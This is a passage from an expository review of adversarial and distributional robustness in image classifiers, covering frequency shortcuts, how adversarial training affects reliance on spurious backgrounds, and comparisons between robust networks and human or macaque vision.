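| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 ± 0.0003 | 0.1 ± 0.0003 |
| Worst change within 4/255 | −0.006 | 0.084 |
| Other class's pattern in its place | −0.01 | −0.1 |

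The noise is ten times as strong as the faint pattern at any one pixel, but it averages out over many values. The worst-case change is much smaller, but it pushes every value in the wrong direction, which is enough to overturn the faint pattern but not the strong one. Only replacing each pattern with the other class's version shows that the classifier relies on both.

Worst-case attacks are therefore a good test for faint patterns, but random noise can be a poor one. Blur and compression fall in between, since they can erase a fine pattern but leave a coarse one. Real networks are not linear, and noise also harms them in other ways. Still, the example may help explain why the chest X-ray network that Mouton and colleagues trained on nonrobust features held up under ordinary corruptions.

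The type of budget matters too. RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a pattern that changes every value by 0.01 has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 · 0.01 ≈ 0.55. The worst change within the ℓ2 budget would weaken this pattern without fully cancelling it, whereas the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about three times what is needed to cancel it. A network that relies on this pattern could therefore pass the ℓ2 test and fail the ℓ∞ test.

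Even the most robust networks may still use some faint patterns. On ImageNet, the top-ranked network classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, but only 62.12% under attack. The attacks therefore overturn about a fifth of its correct answers, though the patterns they exploit are not necessarily spurious.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A classifier can also be too stable. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, contains short sequences of nearly identical pictures, and Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often a classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next. A classifier that labeled every picture "dog" would get a perfect score on this measure because its answer would never change.

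Jacobsen and co-authors, and later Tramèr and co-authors (2020), drew attention to a less obvious version of this problem, excessive invariance, in which a robust model may keep its answer when a change has altered the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four altered versions of a photograph of rose hips, each with the same largest pixel change of 240/255. The versions with added noise, motion blur or changed colour saturation still show rose hips, but the fourth shows another class. A classifier that is stable under every change of that size has to wrongly label the fourth picture "rose hip" too.

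The usual definition of robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer for the altered picture with the label of the original. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that this measures stability rather than correctness, and conclude that perfect robust accuracy might be neither achievable nor desirable.

Their example needs a change 60 times the size of the ImageNet budget. Researchers choose the standard budgets so that the true label should stay the same, and for photographs of animals it almost always will. But if the only sign of a disease in a medical image were a shadow three brightness steps darker than the surrounding tissue, a budget of 4/255 would let an attacker remove the shadow. Training for robustness within that budget would then push the network to ignore the disease.

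A classifier that relies on a shortcut is also excessively invariant. One that uses the horse tag still predicts "horse" when someone replaces the horse with a car but leaves the tag. RobustBench and ImageNet-C do not include such changes, because their alterations are meant to preserve the label.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose to measure a change by its direction as well as its size. They call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The threat of a change δ to a picture x is

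d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is how far one can move along u before the label changes. If the label changes after 10 units and δ moves 4 units in that direction, the threat is 0.4. Noise tends to get a low value even when it is strong, because it rarely points towards another class.

In practice, the method estimates unsafe directions from training pictures of other classes, which might bring spurious features back in. If nearly all the landbirds in the training set stand on land, the direction from a waterbird to a landbird includes replacing the water with land. The measure could then count a change of background as a step towards a different label, and a robustness test built on it would leave out the change that exposes the shortcut. The method can use outlines of the object, which might reduce this problem.

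### Shortcuts made of frequencies

Some cues, such as frequency shortcuts, survive small pixel changes but are hard for people to name. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that carry gradual changes in brightness to fine ones that carry detail. A network uses a frequency shortcut when it recognises a class from only a small set of these waves.

In 2023, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. Their method has three steps:

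1. Remove one frequency from all test pictures of a class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and keep the 5% whose removal raised the loss most.
3. Filter the whole test set so that only these frequencies remain, and count how often the network names the class correctly and how often it names it wrongly.

The second count matters because a filter could make every picture look like a zebra. The table shows results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. The last column comes from a new set of drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions. Each class in this set is related to one of the original ten.

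| Class | Recognised in full pictures | Recognised from 5% of frequencies | Other pictures given this label after filtering | Related class in the new set, recognised in full pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96 | 80 | 11.8 | Horse: 2.9 |
| Siamese cat | 98 | 80 | 3.6 | Tabby cat: 27.1 |
| Container ship | 94 | 54 | 18.9 | Fishing vessel: 42.9 |

On the new set, the network averaged 36.7% over all ten classes. Wang and colleagues argue that it failed on horses because horses lack the stripes it relied on, and did well on fishing vessels because they share the container ship's texture. In their view, a network falsely appears to generalise when its shortcut is also present in the new test set.

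This is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. The network could output only ten classes, so the "correct" answer for a horse was "zebra", which a person would not give either. Fire trucks had the best score, 61.4%, although the team had found no shortcut for the related class, trailer truck. The container ship frequencies biased the network's answers without helping it distinguish fishing vessels from other images. When the team kept only those frequencies in the new set, the network labelled 21% of fishing vessels as ships, but also 34% of everything else.

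Another of the team's examples is more convincing. The network classified a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.84% confidence. When the team blended that photograph (40%) with one of a horse (60%), the network still classified the result as a zebra, with 97.26% confidence. It classified the horse photograph alone as an ox.

Changing the training pictures weakened or removed some shortcuts but strengthened or created others. Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each picture, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Training on pictures in the style of paintings removed both shortcuts but created a strong one for Siamese cats. From the frequencies in that shortcut alone, the network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats, but it also labelled 55% of the other pictures as Siamese cats.

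### When the shortcut survives the test

A shortcut can raise a classifier's score on a robustness test. Suppose blur cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the horse's shape from 96% to 70%, while the tag stays legible and still matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the tag then scores 25 points more on blurred pictures. ImageNet-C would favour the tag classifier, because blurring leaves the tags on the same pictures. If the tag were equally common on horses and cars, the tag classifier would score 50%, 20 points less than the shape classifier.

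Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for this effect across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Removing frequencies one at a time would have taken an estimated 354 days for a single network, so they searched in stages. They divided the spectrum into large patches, sampled random combinations containing 60% of them, and kept the combinations that gave the network the lowest loss. They then repeated this within the best combinations, using smaller patches each time. The search took about nine days and, after six stages, left about 5% of the spectrum for each class. It also tested frequencies in combination, which the one-at-a-time method could not do.

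A class counted as a shortcut class if the network recognised more than a chosen share of its pictures from those frequencies alone. The team compared these classes with the rest in two ResNets and two attention-based networks:

- On ImageNet-C, the networks generally did better on shortcut classes, as they did on undamaged pictures.
- On the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, the two groups of classes were close.
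- On the paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet-R, the networks did worse on shortcut classes.

The team attributes the pattern to texture. Corruptions leave much of the texture in place, whereas drawings and cartoons remove or replace it. The first result is not strong evidence by itself, since shortcut classes may be easier to recognise. The reversal on ImageNet-R is harder to explain that way, because the same classes had been easier for the networks in ordinary photographs.

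A comparison of two networks gives a similar result. A compact transformer (CCT) and a ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 80.6% and 80.1%. The transformer had more frequency shortcuts than any other network in the study, yet it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for the ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency shortcuts do little harm under corruption, and may even help, if the network also learns other features. But the two networks differ in design, so this comparison can't show that the shortcuts caused the higher score.

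The count of shortcut classes is also uncertain, because the 2025 criterion is based only on how many pictures of a class the network recognises after filtering, not on how many pictures of other classes it mislabels as that class. At the strictest threshold, a ResNet-18 had one shortcut class, "window screen". It recognised 66% of the full pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. The team takes this to mean that the network relied mainly on the frequencies left after filtering, but the filter may make any picture look like wire mesh. Mesh is also arguably a core feature of a window screen, so relying on it may not be a shortcut.

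The networks also did better on shortcut classes under a worst-case attack with a budget of 4/255, especially when the shortcuts were strong. The team concludes that frequency shortcuts can make a network more robust to adversarial changes. But their attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss and is much weaker than AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues warn that a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would show whether the advantage is real.

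## Can training for pixel robustness increase reliance on shortcuts?

Robustness tests miss many shortcuts, but training for robustness might still change how much a classifier relies on them. Adversarial training discourages the use of some faint patterns, but it may increase reliance on stronger cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved that adversarial training can make a simple linear model use a spurious feature that ordinary training would ignore. They also found signs of the same effect in image classifiers.

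### The loss under attack

Their model predicts a number instead of a class. The true value is y = θ\*·x + noise, where x is a list of core and spurious features and θ\* gives the spurious ones zero weight. The features are normally distributed and may be correlated. A model with weights θ predicts θ·x, so its error is e = y − θ·x. With unlimited data, ordinary training learns θ\* and ignores the spurious features, because they add no information about y once the core features are known.

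Now an attacker may add a change δ to x, with an ℓp size of at most ε. The average loss under the worst change follows in four steps:

1. The change moves the prediction by θ·δ. The most it can move it is ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The quantity ‖θ‖q is the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack it is their length, for an ℓ∞ attack the sum of their absolute values, and for an ℓ1 attack the largest absolute value.
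2. The attacker picks the direction that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|e| + ε‖θ‖q)², or e² + 2ε‖θ‖q|e| + ε²‖θ‖q².
3. Over all examples, e² averages σ², the ordinary squared error. Since e follows a bell curve around zero, |e| averages c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.
4. The average loss is therefore σ² + 2c₁σε‖θ‖q + ε²‖θ‖q², which rearranges to

adversarial loss = (1 − c₁²)σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)².

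The loss grows with both the ordinary error and the dual norm of the weights, so shrinking the weights can lower the loss even if it adds some error. When the core weights shrink, a correlated spurious feature can partly correct the resulting error. Whether using that feature lowers the total loss depends on the type of attack. Moayeri and colleagues also show that the loss is convex, so it has no misleading local minima. The reliance on spurious features therefore comes from the training objective rather than from a failure to optimize it.

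### An example with two features

Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has a variance of 0.01, and ε is 0.5. The ordinary error is then

σ² = (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂² + 1.6·(θ₁ − 1)·θ₂ + 0.01.

For the weights (0.7, 0.2), this gives 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.096 + 0.01 = 0.044, so σ is 0.210. The weight vector has length √0.53 = 0.728. The loss under an ℓ2 attack is 0.363 · 0.044 + (0.798 · 0.210 + 0.5 · 0.728)² = 0.298. The table compares this mixed model with the true weights and with the best model that uses only the core feature.

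| Weights (core, spurious) | Ordinary error | Loss under ℓ2 attack | Loss under ℓ∞ attack | Ordinary error if the correlation becomes −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.044 | 0.298 | 0.397 | 0.236 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, the mixed model performs better than every core-only model, and weights of about (0.79, 0.15) perform slightly better still, at 0.292. But when the correlation flips, the mixed model's ordinary error rises more than fivefold, while the core-only model is unaffected.

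An ℓ2 attacker with a fixed budget puts all of it into the core feature when the model uses only that feature. A model that uses both features forces the attacker to split the budget, which weakens the attack. The attack's effect depends on the length of the weight vector. With the core weight at 0.93, raising the spurious weight from 0 to 0.05 increases that length by only 0.001 but cuts the ordinary error from 0.0149 to 0.0118. Under an ℓ1 attack, only the largest weight counts, so adding a smaller spurious weight doesn't strengthen the attack at all.

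An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so spreading weight across features gives no protection. Each unit of weight adds equally to the damage the attacker can do, but a unit on the spurious feature reduces error only 0.8 times as much as a unit on the core feature. The best model therefore gives the spurious feature no weight.

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are multiplied by five, a weight of 0.04 lets it contribute as much to the output as a weight of 0.2 did before, and the mixed model's loss under the ℓ∞ attack falls from 0.397 to 0.305, below the core-only model's 0.322. In this example, the spurious feature is worth using at any scale above 1/0.8 = 1.25.

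For images, a cue's scale is roughly how much pixel values must change before the cue indicates another class. Replacing water with grass requires large changes, while the small changes allowed in training may be enough to erase a faint camera trace. The theory therefore suggests that ℓ∞ training should discourage reliance on faint cues but may encourage reliance on backgrounds.

Moayeri and colleagues also simulated a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, spurious features took up a larger share of the squared weights as the attack budget grew. Under ℓ1 attacks with very large budgets, that share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, so it would be 60% if six of ten features were spurious. When the team disturbed the correlations, models that used all the features were always more vulnerable than models that used only core features.

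The proof assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which fits a spurious background better than a spurious object colour. It also assumes unlimited data. Networks use shortcuts even after ordinary training, so the theorem describes an additional pressure towards shortcuts rather than their origin.

### Twenty networks and a test set from people's homes

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the effect in real networks, using 20 adversarially trained ResNets that other researchers had released. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with each size trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56.1% for the one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5% for the one trained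 with the largest ℓ∞ budget.

The team compared two kinds of distribution shift. ImageNet-C leaves objects in their usual surroundings, while ObjectNet changes the surroundings. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet by paying 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. They used an app to tell each person which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), how to turn the object, and whether to photograph it from the top, the side or an angle. They kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. They released no training set, so that models could not learn the dataset's quirks.

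Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet the adversarially trained networks lost more than that. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that these networks lose extra accuracy specifically when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations.

The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy may fall simply because a network is less accurate overall, without any extra reliance on shortcuts, and this weakens the comparison. Barbu and colleagues tested six ordinary networks, from AlexNet in 2012 to much stronger ones in 2018, and all lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. Suppose the loss is always 42 points. A network with 75% on ImageNet would then score 33% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.44, and a network with 55% would score 13%, a ratio of 0.24.

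Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose a better control. They plot many ordinary models' accuracy on the shifted test set against their accuracy on the standard one and fit a curve, β. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted set minus what the curve predicts:

ρ = accuracy(shifted) − β(accuracy(standard)).

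Taori and colleagues' collection of 204 ImageNet models includes several adversarially trained ones. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet very well (r² = 0.95). Among the non-standard models, resistance to adversarial attacks had a correlation of only −0.26 with effective robustness. The negative sign agrees with Moayeri's conclusion, but the correlation is weak, and Taori and colleagues describe the two measures as largely uncorrelated.

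ObjectNet also varies object rotation and viewpoint, not just the background. Averaged over classes, a ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between viewpoints. A chair seen from above shows different core features, although Moayeri and colleagues write that only spurious features change in ObjectNet.

Clutter can also lower accuracy. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 ObjectNet photographs and tested networks on only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 percentage points overall, and accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Cropping removes the background and other objects and makes the target larger, so a poor ObjectNet score can have several causes.

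On another natural shift, the renditions of ImageNet-R, the result was the opposite. Taori and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network with an added denoising step scored 22.7 points higher than expected from its standard accuracy, and 5.7 points higher than its counterpart without these measures. Renditions lack much of the usual texture, so adversarial training may reduce dependence on texture while increasing dependence on backgrounds.

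### Direct tests of the background

Tests that change only the background give clearer evidence. Moayeri and colleagues used four:

- Relative core sensitivity compares the damage from noise inside and outside the core region.
- Relative foreground sensitivity does the same for whole objects in RIVAL10, a set that groups 20 ImageNet classes into ten.
- The ImageNet-9 background gap is the accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes.
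- On Waterbirds, they measured the accuracy lost when the background contradicts the kind of bird.

For RIVAL10 and Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a new final layer, which kept the network's robust features intact.

| Test | Ten networks with ℓ2 training | Ten networks with ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative foreground sensitivity | Fell as the budget grew | Fell |
| Relative core sensitivity | Fell as the budget grew | Did not fall consistently |
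| Larger ImageNet-9 gap than the ordinary network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger Waterbirds gap than the ordinary network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results agree across all four tests, and the gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the budget. The ℓ∞ results are mixed. We would expect five out of ten if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect on the background gap.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference between the two sensitivity scores. A small change might make a background fit the wrong class when there are 1,000 classes, many with similar surroundings, but it would take a larger change with ten very different classes. Backgrounds would therefore have a smaller scale in the 1,000-class task, where the theory predicts less reliance on them under ℓ∞ training. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not measure the scale of any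 background.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one ImageNet-9 comparison, the robust ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds became random, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. These losses are relative to each network's starting accuracy, which was lower for the robust network, so part of the near-doubling may come from dividing by a smaller number. For example, a 6-point drop would be a 7.5% loss from 80% accuracy but a 10% loss from 60%.

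Robust networks' lower accuracy could itself make them rely more on backgrounds, since Xiao and colleagues had found that less accurate ordinary networks suffer more when backgrounds change. Ideally, Moayeri and colleagues would have compared each robust network with an ordinary one of equal accuracy. They did not, but their data allow a partial check. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 have similar accuracies on clean pictures, 62.8% and 63.9%, and the other budgets pair up similarly. The ℓ2 networks still relied more on backgrounds overall. The theorem predicts this difference, which low accuracy alone cannot easily explain.

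Other networks gave similar results. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, a wider ResNet-50 had a background gap 50% larger than its ordinary counterpart's, with the gap here measured in absolute points. Five other convolutional designs with ℓ2 training also relied more on backgrounds. But some of the wide networks with ℓ∞ training seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary one. The theorem can explain why such a network would ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would use one less than an ordinary network does, and the team left that case open.

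### A tint that resists attack

Many researchers had blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious features. If these features fully explained it, adding one to the training data should make a classifier easier to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They tinted most pictures from the first five classes red and most from the other five green, and reversed the tints in the remaining pictures. They then trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and attacked it on test pictures tinted in the same pattern.

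The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network did under attack. This advantage was up to four times as large as on clean pictures. Brightening one group of classes and darkening the other had a similar effect.

The reason is that the tint is too large for an attacker to erase. It added 0.25 to one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 values per channel, so the ℓ2 length of the change is up to √1,024 · 0.25 = 8, which is 16 times the attacker's usual budget of 0.5. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the tint is a robustly useful feature, although it has nothing to do with what a frog or a truck is. Being nonrobust and being spurious are therefore separate properties, and adversarial training acts on nonrobustness.

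The team repeated the test with real backgrounds by fine-tuning networks on ImageNet-9 pictures whose backgrounds came either from the same class or from random classes. In nearly all cases, same-class backgrounds raised accuracy under attack more than they raised ordinary accuracy. The test pictures kept the same link between background and class, so the shortcut still worked.

Borji fine-tuned three ResNet-18s on 700 photographs from ten classes, using full pictures for one, only the area in a box around the object for another, and the object alone on a dark background for the third. The third was the most accurate (80.3%, against 66.9% for full pictures) and the most robust to attacks. Moayeri and colleagues kept a background in every picture and changed only how much it revealed about the class. Their finding is compatible with Borji's because an informative background can be better than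 a random one and still worse than none.

### When ℓ∞ attacks reduce the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed ℓ∞ results. It analyzes a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centered at +μ₁ for one label and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature follows a bell curve centered at +μ₂ or −μ₂, but the sign of its center matches the label in only a share ζ of the training examples. A feature's separability is the squared ratio of its center's distance from zero to its spread, so a more separable feature is easier to classify by.

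Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into two stages. They find the best classifier for the clean data, shift every training example once against that classifier, and find the best classifier for the shifted data. They evaluate both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

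They found no consistent benefit from training with ℓ2 attacks. Training with ℓ∞ attacks reduced reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation was moderate, for a wide range of separabilities, and when the correlation was strong but the core feature was more separable. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, training with either attack could make the classifier worse on balanced data.

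The table illustrates this pattern in the same setting, giving the spurious weight as a percentage of the core weight. Both features have a spread of 1. The ℓ∞ attacker can move each feature by up to 0.1, and the ℓ2 attacker can make a change of length up to 0.14, following Wang and colleagues' scaling. Their theoretical results are for a budget of 0.01, so the effects here are larger.

| Spurious feature matches label | Distance from zero (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
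|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1, 1 | 28% | 25% | 31% |
| 95% | 1, 2 | 89% | 126% | 127% |
| 95% | 2, 1 | 35% | 33% | 36% |

The average evidence each feature gives for the correct label roughly explains these numbers. In the first row, the spurious feature points to the correct label in 75% of examples and to the wrong one in 25%, so its average evidence is 0.5, compared with 1 for the core feature. The ℓ∞ attack subtracts 0.1 from each, which is a fifth of the spurious evidence but only a tenth of the core evidence. In the second row, the spurious feature averages 1.8 and the core feature 1, so the core feature loses proportionally more. An ℓ2 attack subtracts more from the feature with the larger weight. In the first row, it subtracts about 0.14 from the core feature and 0.04 from the spurious one.

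The benefit here is much smaller than the harm. On examples where the spurious feature is misleading, the ℓ∞ attack raises accuracy from 75.6% to 76.5% in the first row but lowers it from 28% to 17% in the second.

The two theories reach different conclusions mostly because they start from different assumptions. In Moayeri's regression, the core features contain all the available information about the answer, so ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight and adversarial training can only add some. In the 2026 setting, the core feature is noisy, so the best ordinary classifier already uses the spurious feature, and adversarial training can raise or lower its weight. Real networks are more like the second case, since ordinary training leaves them dependent on backgrounds. In both theories, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack favours the spurious feature when it is strong compared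 with the core feature.

### Beyond linear models and older networks

The evidence for the 2026 conditions comes entirely from synthetic data. Wang and colleagues generated two-dimensional data that matched their assumptions and trained linear classifiers on it. The results resembled the theory's predictions, and so did those of standard adversarial training, which updates the attack at every step. This supports the two-stage simplification for linear models, but the team has no full theory of the standard procedure. They did not use photographs because they could control how often a cue in them matches the label but could not easily measure how separable the cue is.

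Separability may be the main obstacle to using the theory. To predict whether ℓ∞ training would help on Waterbirds, a developer would need to know how easily a particular network can separate birds and backgrounds. Separability depends on both the network and the pictures, and it changes during training.

The image classifiers Moayeri and colleagues tested were all convolutional networks. Neither study includes vision transformers or encoders trained on captioned images, so it is uncertain whether the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training holds for them. Newer robust models lose less accuracy on clean images than the most robust of the 20 ResNets did, which should make fair comparisons easier.

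Both studies also leave out hidden cues in real photographs. The JPEG experiment by Stojnić and colleagues would be a good starting point because it controls exactly how compression relates to class. Researchers could repeat it with ordinary and adversarially trained networks of equal accuracy, then add a version that uses backgrounds as the cue. Light compression often changes pixel values by only a few intensity levels, so if the linear results hold for deep networks, ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4/255 should weaken reliance on compression but not on backgrounds.

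## Do pixel-robust classifiers sort images as people do?

A classifier that sorted every picture as people do could hardly depend on a cue hidden from people, because that cue would almost never change its answer. Adversarial training makes networks resemble human vision in some ways, though it may increase their reliance on backgrounds. The limits of this resemblance show up when two robust networks disagree about a picture.

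### Changes that mean something to people

Small image changes computed to alter an ordinary network's output usually look like noise, while those computed for an adversarially trained network often look like parts of an object. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that a picture can be roughly reconstructed from a robust network's internal numbers alone. Adjusting one picture until its numbers approach those of another also seems to give it the second picture's main visible features.

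Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether such changes affect people. They used several ResNet-50 networks to alter photographs from nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab, by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 or less does not stop people from recognising an object. They showed 119 people the altered photographs, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose one of the nine classes.

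The most effective changes came from a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Changes with an ℓ2 length of 30 made people name a different class from the original about 90% of the time. Changes aimed at a particular class made people choose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a photograph from the target class.

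A change of length 30 is ten times the training budget. Spread evenly over the picture, it would move every value by about 20 steps out of 255, so people can probably see it. The experiment shows that changes that make a robust network classify a picture as a dog also tend to make it look like a dog to people, but it does not show that invisible noise fools people. The match was incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as strong as a second network of the same kind did. Changes made using ℓ∞-trained networks also shifted people's answers much less than those made using ℓ2-trained networks.

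### Neurons in monkeys

Robust networks also resemble the visual system in how strongly they react to small image changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage in the brain's recognition of objects. Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive to small worst-case changes as the IT sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because the team could only estimate which changes would affect them most.

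Equally sensitive systems can be sensitive to different things, so Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested whether a network could be used to control neurons' firing. A standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted the neurons' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to alter ten photographs in ways intended to make firing at a recording site rise or fall in small steps. Firing followed the intended steps with an average correlation of 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308.

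Those averages come from only five sites per monkey, but a conference abstract by Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a similar result with five macaques and ten networks. The pictures from adversarially trained networks looked more "shape-like" and those from the others more "texture-like". Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, made subtle changes to photographs that shifted the activity of small groups of neurons, typically by 2.7 standard deviations of their usual responses. Their model predicted larger effects than the neurons showed.

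The evidence for human brains is less direct. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, built models that predict brain-scan responses from networks' internal activations. Tiny changes to a picture shifted the predictions far more when the models used standard networks than when they used pixel-robust ones. Nobody scanned people viewing the altered pictures, so these results concern the stability of the models, not of the brain.

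### Different pictures, same response

All these experiments follow a network's own directions of change. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead studied which differences a network ignores. To make each "model metamer", they started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's responses at one layer matched its responses to a real photograph. Every later layer depends only on that layer, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. If the network ignored only differences that people ignore, people would recognise the object in the metamer too.

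People recognised metamers matched to late layers of standard networks hardly more often than chance, and many of these images looked like noise. Adversarial training made metamers clearly more recognisable, but training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not. The late-layer metamers of every adversarially trained network were still less recognisable than photographs.

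More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network. The two were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

The reason is partly logical. Adversarial robustness requires a network to give the same label to pictures that look alike to people, but it also allows the network to give that label to pictures that look different to them. A robust network can therefore still be excessively invariant.

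Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how wide the gap can be. For each class, they considered all the pictures to which a network gives that class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from noise and adjusting it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in:

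dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the dimension is 10.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10, while samples from an ordinary network had a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, dimension tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks confidently accepted far more pictures than people would. Only the few classes with the lowest dimensions showed signs of matching human perception.

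The figure of 3,060 probably depends partly on the method. A small change to noise is enough to make an ordinary network confidently answer "cat", so the samples still vary in almost every direction, as noise does. These networks also cannot answer "none of these". A network could handle noise badly and still agree with people about pictures that contain an object.

### Making two classifiers disagree

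Ordinary photographs are poor tests for comparing accurate classifiers, because the classifiers mostly agree on them. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example in which owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, and a network separates the two by the traces each camera leaves in the image. The network would agree with people on similar photographs while using a cue they cannot see.

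A controversial stimulus is a picture to which two models give clearly different answers, such as a digit that one calls a 3 and the other a 7. At least one model must be wrong, and a person's answer can show which. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte points out in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that the models can both be wrong if the picture looks like neither digit to people.

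Golan and colleagues adjusted individual pixels to create images that networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures would classify differently. For pairs of ordinary networks, the resulting images were usually unrecognizable. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted 60 people's judgements better than the ordinary networks did, but a hybrid network that had also learned which pictures are likely to occur did better still. No network predicted people's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

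### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues applied the method to robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). To avoid unrecognisable pictures, they searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The pictures did not always look natural, but all contained object-like forms.

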